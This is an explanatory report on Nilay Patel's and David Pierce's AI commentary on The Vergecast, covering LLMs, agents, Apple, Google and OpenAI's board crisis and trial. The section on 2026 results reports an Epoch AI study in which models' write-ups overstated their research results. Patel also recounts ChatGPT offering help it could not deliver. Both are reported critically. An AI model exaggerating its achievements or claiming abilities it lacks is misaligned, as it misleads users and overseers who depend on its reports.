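# Nilay Patel's AI commentary on The Vergecast with David Pierce

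## What The Vergecast is and how its hosts talk about AI

The Vergecast is a technology news podcast from The Verge, a US website that reviews gadgets and reports on the companies that make them. It began in November 2011, the month the site launched. Every Friday, Nilay Patel, the site's editor-in-chief, and David Pierce, its editor-at-large, discuss the week's news. In the spring of 2026, most of their main stories were about artificial intelligence. Patel has long argued on the show that AI companies promise things their technology cannot do. Pierce agrees, but is more hopeful about the products.

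Patel trained as a lawyer, joined the gadget site Engadget in 2008 and left with several colleagues in 2011 to start The Verge, which he has edited since 2014. He also hosts Decoder, an interview podcast. Pierce, a reviewer by habit, worked at Wired, the Wall Street Journal (where he wrote the personal technology column) and the news site Protocol before returning to The Verge, as the journalist Casey Newton recounts in Platformer's *The man who tried 200 to-do apps has some advice about AI*. Pierce writes Installer, a newsletter about things to download and watch, and hosts Version History, a podcast about old products. He advised Newton's listeners to replace the word "AI" with "software" whenever the hype became too much.

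Two technical terms come up often on the show. A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. LLMs power OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task itself, such as finding and buying a pair of shoes, instead of only answering questions.

### The Friday episode and the changes of 2026

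For most of the period this report covers, the show came out twice a week, with Patel and Pierce on Fridays and Pierce and other staff on Tuesdays. It went daily on June 1, 2026. According to The Verge, Pierce now leads the Monday to Thursday episodes, and he and Patel still host together on Fridays.

A Friday episode usually opens with the hosts talking about their own lives and gadgets. On April 10, 2026, they discussed an old iMac they hoped to repurpose and some productivity tools built with AI. On March 27, they discussed a flight Patel feared he would miss. Two or three main stories follow, with advertising breaks between them. The episode ends with the lightning round, in which the hosts take turns presenting shorter items. The nine Friday episodes that The Verge lists between March 20 and May 22, 2026, last from 84 to 109 minutes. In six of them, the main story was AI or a company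 that makes it, and the other three also included AI news.

The hosts explained The Vergecast's daily schedule in the May 22, 2026 episode, *The post-search Google era begins*. They said one story a day would be easier to title, find on YouTube and finish properly, and they expected the Friday episode to get shorter as the other episodes covered some of the week's news.

The hosts first addressed corporate news. About two days earlier, Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's media company, had agreed to buy about half of Vox Media, which then owned The Verge. Fortune (2026) reported that the purchase included New York magazine but not The Verge. It also included the Vox Media name and the podcast network, which alarmed listeners. The hosts replied that the network sells advertising for the show but has no say over its content and does not own its feed, so it would become an outside supplier. They expected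 the newsroom's work to stay the same and thought a smaller company might be a better one.

Those remarks are sometimes easy to misread because a second sale soon followed. The hosts' reassurances on May 22 concerned only the Murdoch deal. On June 18, less than four weeks after they described an independent, slimmed-down company, Penske Media, the publisher of Variety and Rolling Stone, announced a deal for the brands that Murdoch had not bought. TheWrap's *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch* lists The Verge among those brands and names PMX as the new Penske subsidiary that runs them. Penske was already Vox Media's largest shareholder, according to AdTech Today's *PMC Acquires Vox Media Brands Including The Verge, Eater and Thrillist* (2026).

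### A television, then ChatGPT

The Vergecast's December 5, 2025 episode, *It's code red for ChatGPT*, illustrates how the show mixes AI with other topics. The title refers to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's order to pause side projects and concentrate on ChatGPT. The hosts discuss the order after a long complaint about a television, followed by segments on a folding phone and the move of Apple's head of interface design to Meta.

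On Black Friday, Pierce had bought Samsung's Frame, a television that displays a painting when nobody is watching it, partly because Patel told him to. He was furious because the software was slow, the power button did something different each time, and he couldn't find HBO Max after installing it, since the menu was translucent and lay over an advertisement. Patel, who owns two Frames, was unsympathetic. He had been calling it a bad television on the show for years.

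They then disagreed about the picture quality, which Pierce thought was fine. Patel replied that "fine" only reflects what a buyer expects. Phone makers moved to better screens because people look closely at their phones, and everybody would complain if a phone used the Frame's panel. People who buy a Frame care most about how it looks when it is off, so Samsung can charge them a high price for old display technology. Pierce partly accepted this but was still glad he had bought the Frame, because it hung on the wall and looked like art, as he wanted.

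Pierce and Patel had a similar exchange about ChatGPT. Pierce said most people do not care that chatbots make things up. Patel said the problem was that ChatGPT also claims abilities it doesn't have. He had asked it whether a quoted price for servicing his car's transmission was reasonable, and it had offered to find him somewhere cheaper nearby. When he accepted, the results included a garage in Canada. He said it was pointless to hire people to polish such a product while its engine was "two drunk hamsters on a wheel that's broken".

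In both cases Patel checks whether the product does what the buyer was led to expect, and he refuses to take a satisfied customer as proof of quality. This is a reviewer's test, and a fair one for a product on sale, but the verdict holds only for the product as it was at the time. That December, Patel wanted ChatGPT to call every repair shop and collect the prices. By May 22, 2026, the hosts of The Vergecast were discussing Google's plan for a search agent that phones local businesses, and their complaint was now that the call in the demonstration did not resemble any real conversation.

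### The running jokes

Many of the show's jokes come from taking the industry's language literally. Pierce introduces each episode as "the flagship podcast of" something new. On December 5, 2025, it was "Code Reds", and Patel pointed out that memos declaring an emergency do not make a company less chaotic. In *Siri is a Gemini* (January 16, 2026), it was "foundation model Foundations", after Apple and Google announced that Google's models would underlie Apple's own. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which other products are built, and a listener had asked what the foundation of one could be. Another opening, "being unconstrained by truth", comes from a description of Altman in the links for the April 10 episode.

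The hosts are harsher about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the hoped-for system that can do whatever a human mind can. Both tend to call it God. OpenAI and Microsoft's contract at the time called for a panel of experts to judge whether AGI had arrived, and on December 5 Patel jokingly proposed the Pope and Mariah Carey as members. He argued that a company that believes AGI is close has little reason to make today's products good, since none of them will matter afterwards. Pierce replied that if he ran the whole industry, he would ban any mention of AGI for two years and have everybody build things worth $10 a month to ordinary people. By the May 1 episode, the contract's AGI terms were gone, and The Verge linked to its own report on the change.

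On December 5 the hosts played a clip of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing data centers in space as one of the company's moonshots. One of them objected that a moonshot is a metaphor and need not involve the moon. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, ended Google's annual developer conference by saying that the world might be standing in the foothills of the singularity, the point at which machines would begin to improve beyond human control. The Verge's headline on the remark ended with "What?" On the May 22 episode the hosts talked at length about how odd the remark sounded after two hours of search boxes and shopping carts. They thought Google had left out the steps that would connect those products to the singularity.

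The Clippy joke is about design and refers to the cartoon paperclip that offered help few people wanted in Microsoft Office in the late 1990s. When Mark Zuckerberg hired Apple's Alan Dye to work on AI glasses, Zuckerberg wrote of treating intelligence "as a new design material". Pierce pictured animated blobs drifting in front of the wearer's eyes as the wearer ordered dinner, and predicted that Meta would end up with a "pretty Clippy". Patel took up the image and added a complaint he has made about products for years, that hiding the controls makes a device harder to use and that people want buttons.

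He then went through his list of what glasses with real augmented reality would need, introducing it with "as always". The display must be bright enough to see in daylight. The battery must power the display, a processor that can recognize whatever the wearer is looking at and draw over it in exactly the right place, and a cellular radio that connects to the AI in the cloud. All of it must be light enough to wear on the face. Pierce considered Meta well ahead of Apple. Patel conceded only that Meta had shipped a display, and noted that it did not label or respond to the world in front of it.

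Patel usually describes an AI agent as a butler sent on an errand. The comparison is a joke, but he also uses it to describe the product that would justify the industry's spending. By that standard, an agent sent to buy shoes fails if it only returns a list of them.

Some of the humor comes from debunking. In the lightning round on March 20, 2026, the hosts discussed two false stories that had spread online, one that ChatGPT had cured a dog's cancer and another that scientists had uploaded a fly to a computer. On April 17 they opened with Allbirds, a shoe company whose shares rose 600 percent when it announced a move into AI.

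The show's longest-running routine, "Brendan Carr is a dummy", has little to do with AI. It is a regular segment about the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and telecoms, and the hosts bill it as "America's favorite podcast within a podcast". The December 5 segment was about AT&T, which was waiting for approval of a $23 billion purchase of radio spectrum when it told the FCC that it was ending its diversity programs. Patel objected on free-market grounds that a regulator has no business telling a private company how to hire. Two weeks later an episode was named after the segment, and The Verge lists it at 121 minutes. Patel regularly invites Carr to come on the show and argue back.

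A listener asked why The Vergecast calls Brendan Carr a "dummy" and nothing stronger. In the April 21 episode (2026), Patel answered that Carr thinks he is clever and that a more sinister name would flatter him. Patel wanted to avoid the impression that "Brendan Carr is an evil genius." The hosts treat AI executives similarly. They play a clip or read a post aloud, then respond as though a friend had said it. This makes the discussion easy to follow, but it suits claims about products better than claims about research, which may sound silly and still be right.

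### Advertisers and disclosures

Companies that the hosts criticize also advertise on the show. On December 5, just before the discussion of OpenAI, an advertisement described Anthropic's Claude as an AI that "actually understands your entire workflow and thinks with you". Minutes later, Patel told Pierce that "the computers don't know anything", and that this was as much a danger to Anthropic as to OpenAI. The same break included an advertisement for Zapier, which sells AI automation, and Amazon's cloud business sponsored the lightning round with a line about AI and innovation. Anthropic sponsored the show again on May 22.

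On the April 21 episode, a listener asked whether all the new sponsored features meant that The Verge was running out of money. Helen Havlak, the publisher, said that advertising still brings in most of the revenue and that subscriptions are growing. Patel said he would turn down some kinds of revenue: "I won't read the ads." Advertisers increasingly want a host to try a product and recommend it, as YouTube creators do, and he regards that as incompatible with journalism. The show instead has the Hype Desk, a segment in which former journalists who now work on the commercial side talk about a sponsor's product so that Patel and Pierce do not have to do so themselves.

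His rule settles who speaks for the sponsor, but the sponsors' money still matters. AI is both a large source of that money and, by Havlak's account, the topic that most readers follow on the site. The December episode is some evidence that an Anthropic advertisement does not soften what Patel says about Anthropic's technology. Grammarly was also among the advertisers on April 21, after the hosts had discussed its Expert Voices feature on March 27, 2026. The reading list for March 27 included an article headed "Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me".

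Google is a harder conflict because it involves the owner. In January 2026 Vox Media sued Google over its monopoly in advertising technology, and Patel said on The Vergecast that week that he had learned of the suit from the company's press statement. He proposed mentioning it whenever the show discussed the web or web advertising, though perhaps not every time Android came up, and asked listeners whether that was enough. "Disclosure is our brand, after all," Pierce said, then wondered aloud whether they sometimes disclosed things to show off. Penske, which acquired The Verge in the June sale, had filed its own suit against Google a few days before Vox Media did.

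## AI products and Patel's claim that language is not intelligence

Patel thinks the AI industry has built its products on a technology that cannot support them. He made this argument in the December 5, 2025 episode, during the discussion of OpenAI's code red. He said LLMs are good with words, but that does not make them intelligent, and the products the companies have promised need intelligence. Pierce answered that the technology could already support many useful products, but nobody had bothered to build them.

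### The argument

Patel's reasoning on The Vergecast has four steps:

1. LLMs predict text, and they do it so well that they have "an incredible facility with language".
2. Language is not intelligence. Either can exist without the other.
3. An agent that goes out onto the web to buy someone a pair of shoes needs "a glimmer of actual intelligence".
4. So LLMs cannot deliver the agents that the companies are promising, and better product design will not help.

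The conclusion depends on the further claim that an LLM has nothing but language. Patel knew the obvious objections. Newer models also handle images and sound, and many write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. He replied that the models still don't know anything, and that chain of thought is just a model "prompting itself over and over again", a description he admitted was reductive. But people work through hard problems by writing down steps too, and he did not explain why a machine could not reason that way.

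Much of this came from an essay by Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, that The Verge published in late November 2025. Patel had helped bring the essay about. After interviewing an education professor on Decoder about AI in schools, he asked whether the professor knew anyone who studied intelligence, and the professor introduced him to Riley. Patel called the essay's title his favorite headline of the past year.

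In The Verge's *Large language mistake*, Riley argues that chatbots are, at their core, models of language. Their makers collect an enormous amount of text and find correlations between words or parts of words to predict what should come next. Riley writes that neuroscience suggests human thinking is largely independent of language. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* highlights one piece of evidence for this, that people who have lost their language can still reason. Riley also says that people create new knowledge when they grow dissatisfied with the old way of describing things. An LLM has no apparent reason to become dissatisfied with its data, so he expects it to end up as a repository of common sense. The hosts loved that phrase and didn't take it as much of an insult, since a giant store of common sense would be very valuable.

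In *The Larger Language Mistake*, a rebuttal to the essay, the blogger rollofthedice2 disputes that this neuroscience can rule out thinking in LLMs. The objection is a good one. Studies of patients can show that the human brain handles language and reasoning separately, but not what a very different system might learn from text, which records a great deal of human reasoning. Riley wrote only that he saw "little reason to believe" that better language modeling would match human intelligence, a caution Patel dropped on the air.

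According to The Verge's *Large language mistake, legal edition*, a Michigan judge cited the essay to justify sanctions over a filing prepared with ChatGPT. The filing mentioned real cases but got their facts wrong. Patel's everyday complaint is much closer to this kind of error than to anything about the brain.

Patel also argued that the industry was starting to agree with him. He mentioned Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had been explaining on podcasts that the models only predict text. The hosts then played a clip from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence. Evans (2025) noted in *30 November 2025* that the interview got "a lot of pick-up".

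Sutskever divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, when companies improved models mainly by making them bigger. He doubted that making them another hundred times bigger would transform everything, and concluded it was time to return to research, "just with big computers". This supports Patel against anyone who thought size alone would be enough, but it does little to support his claim that language is not intelligence. Sutskever did not say in the clip that a system trained on text cannot be intelligent, and he founded his company to build a superintelligent system.

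### Shoes, car repairs and the replies

The shoes came from a test by The Verge's Victoria Song, who had tried the AI browsers, including Chrome with agents in it. None could buy her a pair. Pierce, who edited her article, agreed that the full promise, in which a customer says "I need new shoes" and the right pair arrives the next day at the right price, was a long way off. But he pointed out that the browsers had quickly narrowed the choice to shoes that suited Song, who has wide feet and likes off-white. They could also compare specifications across web pages. Pierce found that useful, though he conceded that it would not pay back what investors had put into OpenAI.

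Patel's example was ChatGPT's offer to find him cheaper car repairs, which had led to the garage in Canada. To Patel, this showed that the model can produce the words it should say without understanding them. Pierce drew the opposite lesson, saying that finding a cheaper garage was "totally, utterly doable with current technology" and exactly the kind of job that suits an LLM. He said nobody had built it because the companies assumed that bigger models would solve the problem. He compared them to people who keep making the internet faster without asking what anyone will do on it. Patel replied that this was how the last bubble happened, and Pierce said that people had then started building things customers liked.

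This is their real disagreement, and one failed search cannot settle it. The search may have failed because the model did not understand the request, or because OpenAI had never connected it to a decent list of local garages. Patel said he wanted to agree with Pierce, and admitted he found AI music and OpenAI's Sora video app fascinating. He still doubted that product managers could fix a problem this basic.

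Pierce also replied that most people do not mind when a chatbot makes things up, which is about whether the products will sell and does not answer Patel's argument about intelligence. Patel also described a conversation with Casey Newton, who lives in San Francisco and was more impressed by agents. By Patel's account, Newton asked him why he felt no wonder at a computer using itself, and told him he was too jaded and lived in New York. Patel happily accepted the point about New York, but rejected the idea that computers would progress directly from clicking around clumsily to doing the job.

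### How the argument held up in 2026

Language models led to AI products more directly than Patel expected. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. The agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026).

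These products count against Patel's conclusion that LLMs could not deliver agents. His view of language could still be right even if he was wrong about agents, either because shopping takes less intelligence than he thought or because the models have learned more than language. The launches do not show how often an agent buys the right shoes at the right price, which is the standard he set.

The year's mathematical results are harder for him, because they bear on whether a system built on language can be intelligent at all. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A day later, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture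 is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. Riley's forecast was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics, because a repository of common sense does not prove theorems that experts had failed to prove for decades.

Riley may still have been right about text prediction on its own. Companies now also train their models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and some of the new ability probably comes from that. But Patel's argument was about the products, which include whatever the companies add.

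An October 2026 result from the research group Epoch AI points the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the group asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. So a model could still do badly at open-ended research and then exaggerate its results, which is similar to what annoyed Patel about the garage.

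### Apple: from a missing Siri to a good one

Patel's verdict changed most clearly on Siri, Apple's voice assistant. In 2024 Apple promised a version that would understand its owner's life and get things done, and used it to sell the iPhone 16. In the spring of 2025, the post for the Vergecast episode *The fake promise of better Siri* said of that version, "it doesn't exist." Patel and Pierce discussed the indefinite delay and asked whether the whole "AI will fix everything" plan had been a mistake. A year later, Apple agreed to pay iPhone owners $250 million for not delivering it, according to a headline in The Verge's reading list for the May 8, 2026 episode.

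In the January 16, 2026 episode on foundation models, Pierce asked whether Apple's decision to use Google's Gemini was prudent or an admission of failure. Patel called it an admission of failure. He said Apple had been convinced that it could run everything on the phone or on its own servers, and the delays proved that it could not. He brought up a principle that Tim Cook, then Apple's acting chief executive, had stated in 2009: Apple should own the main technologies behind its products, and should enter only markets where it can contribute something significant. The two halves of that principle conflict in the case of AI, because the model is a main technology but Apple could not improve on the best ones.

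Patel nevertheless thought that owning the model mattered little for now. Training one is slow and expensive and makes sense mainly for a company that will sell the model to others, which Apple does not do. He told The Vergecast that nobody had yet made the product that brings AI together and justifies the spending, and that Apple was in a position to make it. "I don't think the model underneath it is the important part of that product," he said. Six weeks earlier he had argued that no product could succeed because the model underneath was so bad. The two positions are hard to reconcile, and his January position is close to what Pierce had been telling him in December.

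By June, people were trying the new Siri. On The Vergecast's *Siri is good now??* (2026), Patel said there was a chance it was good. He had not used it, since he was traveling and did not want test software on his phone, but he had watched the technology journalist Joanna Stern use it and heard her rave about it. He gave most of the credit to Apple's rebuilt search index of messages, mail and photos, which let an AI system find things in them. iPhones had never been able to search their owners' messages properly before. He saw no "huge leap forward in AI technology".

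Pierce partly agreed with Patel. He said the index mattered, but Siri had also become far better at understanding requests. One of the hosts said that for two years Siri had responded to requests for a 15-minute timer by setting one for six hours. Pierce suspected that the improvement came from Gemini. Their colleague Allison Johnson had asked Siri what was good for dinner at San Francisco's airport, and it had worked out her terminal from her email and suggested places to eat there. A better index helps Siri find the email, but the system also has to identify the terminal as relevant to the request.

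Patel's explanation lets him praise the product without giving up his view of LLMs. It also weakens the December argument, because a language system with access to the right data proved useful for many errands without any breakthrough in intelligence. He described much of current AI as finding a database, getting access to it, and having the AI read it and return something useful.

He remained unenthusiastic and repeated that there were "no great consumer AI products", meaning nothing good enough to make people pick up a different device. He thought Apple had "Sherlocked" the free version of ChatGPT (slang for building a rival's app into the operating system). He also saw a limit in how Apple keeps data on each device. Every phone, tablet and laptop builds its own index, and Pierce's iPad had failed to answer a question about his calendar because he had never opened the calendar on it.

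They also argued about whether ordinary people want agents that carry out several steps. Pierce thought Apple might be right that most people do not, because they want to order food and are happy to check the order on a screen. Patel described a traveler who lands in Los Angeles and wants a car waiting, the hotel room checked in and dinner on its way. He said this was a normal thing to want and required a multi-step agent, whether or not the traveler knew the term. In December he had used errands like this as examples of what LLMs could not do, but now he used one as an example of what Apple had yet to build.

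By November 2026, the show had begun criticizing Siri's recaps. The Verge's listing for November 20 includes an article about letting Apple's always-listening AI summarize a reporter's life for two weeks, and the matching chapter is titled "Siri Recaps Are Nonsense".

### Google: every example ends in a purchase

In the January episode, Patel said Google was desperate to make AI answers the main form of search, and not because they were the best product. He cited the company's own examples, which were "always, always, always" about buying something. Google had just announced that Gemini could draw on a user's email and photos, and it illustrated the feature with an employee who needed tires for a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Gemini looked at the family's road trips and suggested all-season tires. Patel asked what other tires anyone would buy for a minivan. He argued that Google must move its advertising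 income into AI before ordinary search declines, so it looks for transactions and ends up with silly examples. Pierce was milder. He said shopping was at least a kind of payment that people understand, and probably the least unpleasant way to fund the product.

Google announced more products of this kind, on a larger scale, at its May 2026 conference. It enlarged its search box to take longer questions and let users assign agents to ongoing projects such as apartment hunting, Fortune (2026) reported. It also announced a shopping cart that works across stores. On The Vergecast, the hosts thought the changes to search were significant and many of the products were real improvements. They were less sure that Google knew how its products fit together, since search, the cloud agent Gemini Spark and the app-building tool Canvas all overlapped.

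The hosts were most interested in Canvas. A user who asks for help with a trip gets a small working app with a plan and a way to mark favorites. Its developers had noticed that people mostly ask for the same few things, nearly all of them lists or trackers, so Google could prepare templates and let the AI adjust them. The hosts compared this to the templates in Microsoft Word. They had less patience with an example in which AI produced architectural drawings of a bounce house and sent vendors a formal request for proposals, because renting a bounce house is already easy and nobody does it that way.

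The hosts worried more about the effect on everyone else on the web. Patel calls the moment when Google's search engine stops sending visitors to other sites "Google Zero", and Tsai (2026) quotes his definition from 2024. By May the hosts treated it as having already arrived. They also noted that if Gemini writes a different page for each user, two people who type the same question may get different answers.

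This did not mean that Patel had dropped the argument about language. The following week, Decoder released his interview with Sundar Pichai, *How Sundar Pichai is rethinking Google for the AI era* (2026). The episode's notes link to Riley's essay and to a Verge article headed "If Google can't make AI agents useful, maybe no one can".

### Agents and the DoorDash problem

The Vergecast's *AI agents are invading your PC* (2025), released on November 21, covered Microsoft's effort to put agents all over Windows, starting with the taskbar. According to the show's post, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought people might soon stop using their own computers. Patel took up the same idea in the code red episode on December 5, when he said that the industry's promise had to be a computer that uses itself.

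If that promise came true, it would create a different difficulty, which Patel calls the DoorDash problem after the food delivery company. When someone orders through the DoorDash app today, DoorDash chooses which restaurants to show, sells advertising, suggests a dessert and offers a subscription. If an AI agent places the order instead, the customer never sees the app. DoorDash still has to organize the restaurants and couriers, but it loses the chance to sell anything else. The agent can also compare it with a competitor every time and pick the cheaper one. DoorDash becomes, in the show's phrase, a dumb database. It therefore has good reason to block the agent, and if every service did so, the agent could not order the food.

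The dispute reached Amazon in November 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, had a browler called Comet that could shop on Amazon for its user, allegedly without identifying itself, and Amazon wanted it to stop. Patel and Pierce discussed the fight on The Vergecast on November 7, and two weeks later Patel devoted an episode of his other podcast, Decoder, to it. *The DoorDash Problem* (2025) reports that the chief executives of Lyft, ZocDoc and TaskRabbit had told Patel they were not worried about AI agents, because customers liked their brands or because the work behind the service was too complicated to replace. Amazon had sued, and Perplexity's defense was that "software is labor", which Decoder calls controversial. On that view, an agent works for the customer, and a store has no more right to turn it away than to turn away a human assistant.

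The DoorDash problem is a stronger argument than Patel's claim about language, and it partly undercuts that claim. Agents that cannot buy shoes do not threaten DoorDash, so Patel was warning about the power of agents in the same month that he was getting ready to say they did not work. These positions are consistent if he means that agents will be disruptive once they work. But the DoorDash problem also offers another explanation for some of the failures. An agent may fail to buy the shoes because the store has blocked it rather than because it lacks intelligence, and making it more intelligent would not remove the block.

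Patel applied this to the new Siri in June 2026. Pierce expected Apple to have little trouble persuading developers to open their apps to Siri, and guessed that Patel was about to raise the "door dash problem". Patel replied that Google had an advantage because it did not need to ask developers. He said Google could open a Chrome browser on its own servers and click around DoorDash's website for the user, while Apple depended on the apps on the phone.

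By late 2026 the hosts were discussing agents as products that people had. On November 13 the show covered a new Muse feature for handling forwarded email. A week later it had chapters on testing an agent with email tasks and on the confusion over Google's Spark, which Google had renamed Tasks and made free. According to a headline in the November 20 reading list, Amazon was "talking to every one" of the AI agent companies, a year after it went to court to keep one of them out.

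## OpenAI: the 2023 board crisis, Altman's leadership and the business

On Monday, November 20, 2023, Patel and the reporter Alex Heath joined Pierce for The Verge's *Emergency podcast* (2023), a 69-minute Vergecast episode about OpenAI. They had spent the weekend reporting on the company and did not know how the story would end. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) recounts that the board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive without warning the previous Friday. By Monday the board had named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace him. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had hired Altman, and hundreds of OpenAI employees were threatening to follow him there. Altman was running OpenAI again a few days later.

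Only the notes for that episode are available, and they do not record what Patel thought of the board, Microsoft or the structure that put a nonprofit's directors in charge of the company. The reading list included an article from The Atlantic, which the programmer Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, thought strongly supported one explanation of the firing, that people at OpenAI disagreed deeply about whether to sell the technology quickly or move cautiously. During the crisis, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argued for having such a board, because most people will never care how much OpenAI was worth but will care what the company built and how it released it. It said the board's job was to weigh those things, and that the board had botched it.

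Patel and Pierce discussed the nonprofit again around Halloween 2025, when OpenAI converted to a for-profit business. Based on The Verge's chapter times, they spent more than 20 minutes on the subject, including the press release, Microsoft's role and the AGI panel, which Patel was still joking about in December. The Verge described the way OpenAI and Microsoft talked about AGI as "truly wild".

The Vergecast episode of April 10, 2026, was about Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had just published an investigation of him in The New Yorker. According to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they spoke to more than a hundred people and saw the 2023 firing as a key to the problems with his leadership. The Verge's post for the episode, *Fear and loathing at OpenAI*, mentions the question of whether Altman is the right person to be in charge of such an important technology,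 but does not give Patel's answer. Patel interviewed Farrow on Decoder the following week, in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's "unconstrained" relationship with the truth* (2026). Patel's views are easier to find in the May 8 Vergecast episode, which covered Elon Musk's lawsuit.

### The trial

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later left, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, over its change from a charity to a business. "It is not okay to steal a charity," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). The trial made years of private texts and journal entries public, and the hosts opened the May 8 episode of The Vergecast by reading some of them aloud.

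Pierce asked Patel, who had covered the firing as it happened, what stood out to him. Patel said that he and Heath had broken a lot of news that weekend by texting and calling everyone they could, and that he had kept his own messages very formal. He could now see his sources' messages to each other, and said they "text like children". Altman asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, whether things looked good or bad, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." He asked if she could wrap up soon, because Microsoft wanted an update. As Patel read the exchange, Murati then had to make Altman understand that there was no update, because the board had already fired him.

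Patel thought everyone had "screwed all of this up from top to bottom". The board never presented its evidence or explained why it had removed Altman, beyond saying that he had not been consistently candid, which Patel said could mean anything. Both sides communicated through Murati, who had documented concerns about Altman's management at the board's request and was briefly chief executive. When she told Altman that the directors were convinced of their decision, he had to ask which decision she meant.

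This criticizes how the board handled the firing and leaves open whether the directors had good reasons. Pierce brought up one reason that had come out in testimony. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the board had not felt properly informed about Altman's and Brockman's financial interests. OpenAI had made a deal with a nuclear energy company, and Pierce said both men had invested in that company. Patel found the evidence against them compelling but was struck by how little they had hidden. They had sent Musk long, flattering notes that laid out their plans.

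The board's silence also helped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Patel believed Nadella saw the affair as juvenile and as a threat to Microsoft's investment. Patel said Nadella gained leverage by offering to hire everybody, which could have left the directors with an empty company. The hosts admired how little Nadella had put in writing. Other people kept promising in texts to bring him into the conversation, and then somebody would report that they had just spoken to him by phone.

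Patel reminded listeners that criticizing one side in a lawsuit does not mean praising the other, since each side's lawyers try to make their opponents look as bad as possible. Musk also came across badly in the discussion. He had demanded control of OpenAI, at one point proposing to run it inside Tesla, and left after the others refused. In 2017 he told them he could start another AI company with a single tweet, which Patel called an empty threat. Only a handful of people could do the leading research at the time, and much of the fighting was over where they would work.

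Patel said he had no idea whether a jury would believe that OpenAI had stolen a charity from Musk, who had repeatedly seen the plan and had not read the paperwork. The court ruled against Musk after a three-week trial, according to KQED's *Musk v Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics*. The ruling did not settle whether Altman is the right person to run OpenAI.

As a former lawyer, Patel also thought the trial should worry other executives. An AI assistant becomes more useful with more information, so people give it their email, plans and meeting recordings. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand those records, and Patel expected the next generation of lawsuits to be "amazing". His wife's law firm had just warned that a client who asks ChatGPT about a lawyer's advice can lose the right to keep that advice confidential, and he said courts in New York had ruled that way.

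### Replacing Google search and the iPhone

In the code red episode of December 5, 2025, The Vergecast had already asked whether OpenAI could work as a business. Altman's memo paused work on advertising, health agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Pierce said one reason was that many people now thought Google's Gemini was the better product.

Patel thought model quality was only part of OpenAI's problem. Google can put Gemini in front of people through search, Gmail, YouTube and Docs. It runs Gemini on its own chips, which he had heard last longer and cost less to run than the Nvidia chips OpenAI relies on. It can also pay for everything out of its profits, while OpenAI was "burning other people's money on Nvidia chips". Google had declared a code red of its own after ChatGPT came out. Patel conceded that this might be evidence that code reds work, but it also meant OpenAI now had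 to compete with a much stronger Google.

OpenAI also depends on Apple. Patel said that whenever someone subscribes to ChatGPT on an iPhone, Apple takes 30 percent. He concluded that to pay back its investors, OpenAI would have to succeed at "fully replacing Google as a business and the iPhone", and that neither Google nor Apple was likely to let it. Other companies had a fallback. Patel had heard that if Meta's AI plans failed, it could still use its chips to target advertising.

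He was equally doubtful about OpenAI's hiring of product people, including former Apple designers and former Instagram staff, while many of its best researchers had left. He thought language models could not support the promised products, so he did not expect good designers to make those products succeed. Even Sora 2, which he considered OpenAI's most interesting product, had come from the research team.

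Pierce agreed that OpenAI had to succeed on an enormous scale, because it had made so many commitments that partial success would count as failure. He compared the company to the new Avatar film, whose director, James Cameron, had said it would have to earn twice its huge cost to be worth making. But Pierce thought ChatGPT could become much better even if the models never improved. He considered web search the only meaningful addition since its launch and said the to-do lists, apps and custom chatbots had not worked. He thought ChatGPT still had the users and the brand to become something like an app store for AI.

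Pierce therefore thought Altman was right to focus the company on it. He blamed the delay on the companies' valuations. Investors had paid for the invention of God, he argued, and would be frightened if a company announced a service for phoning car mechanics.

Patel conveyed how much OpenAI had promised, but he gave no figures for what it owed or what search and the iPhone earn, so his argument can't be used to work out how much money would be enough. He also considered only consumer products, which became a larger omission in 2026.

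### The phone and the turn to business customers

By May 2026 there were reports that OpenAI was working on a phone. Patel first responded on the May 8 episode that the code red was supposed to have ended the side projects, and now OpenAI was making "the one product that will not succeed". Pierce also expected it to fail, but argued that OpenAI had to try. Altman wants a device that constantly records what is happening around its owner, and Apple would not give another company that kind of access to the iPhone. Apple was also removing apps that let people build other apps. If OpenAI wanted AI to write software for its users on demand, it would need its own phone.

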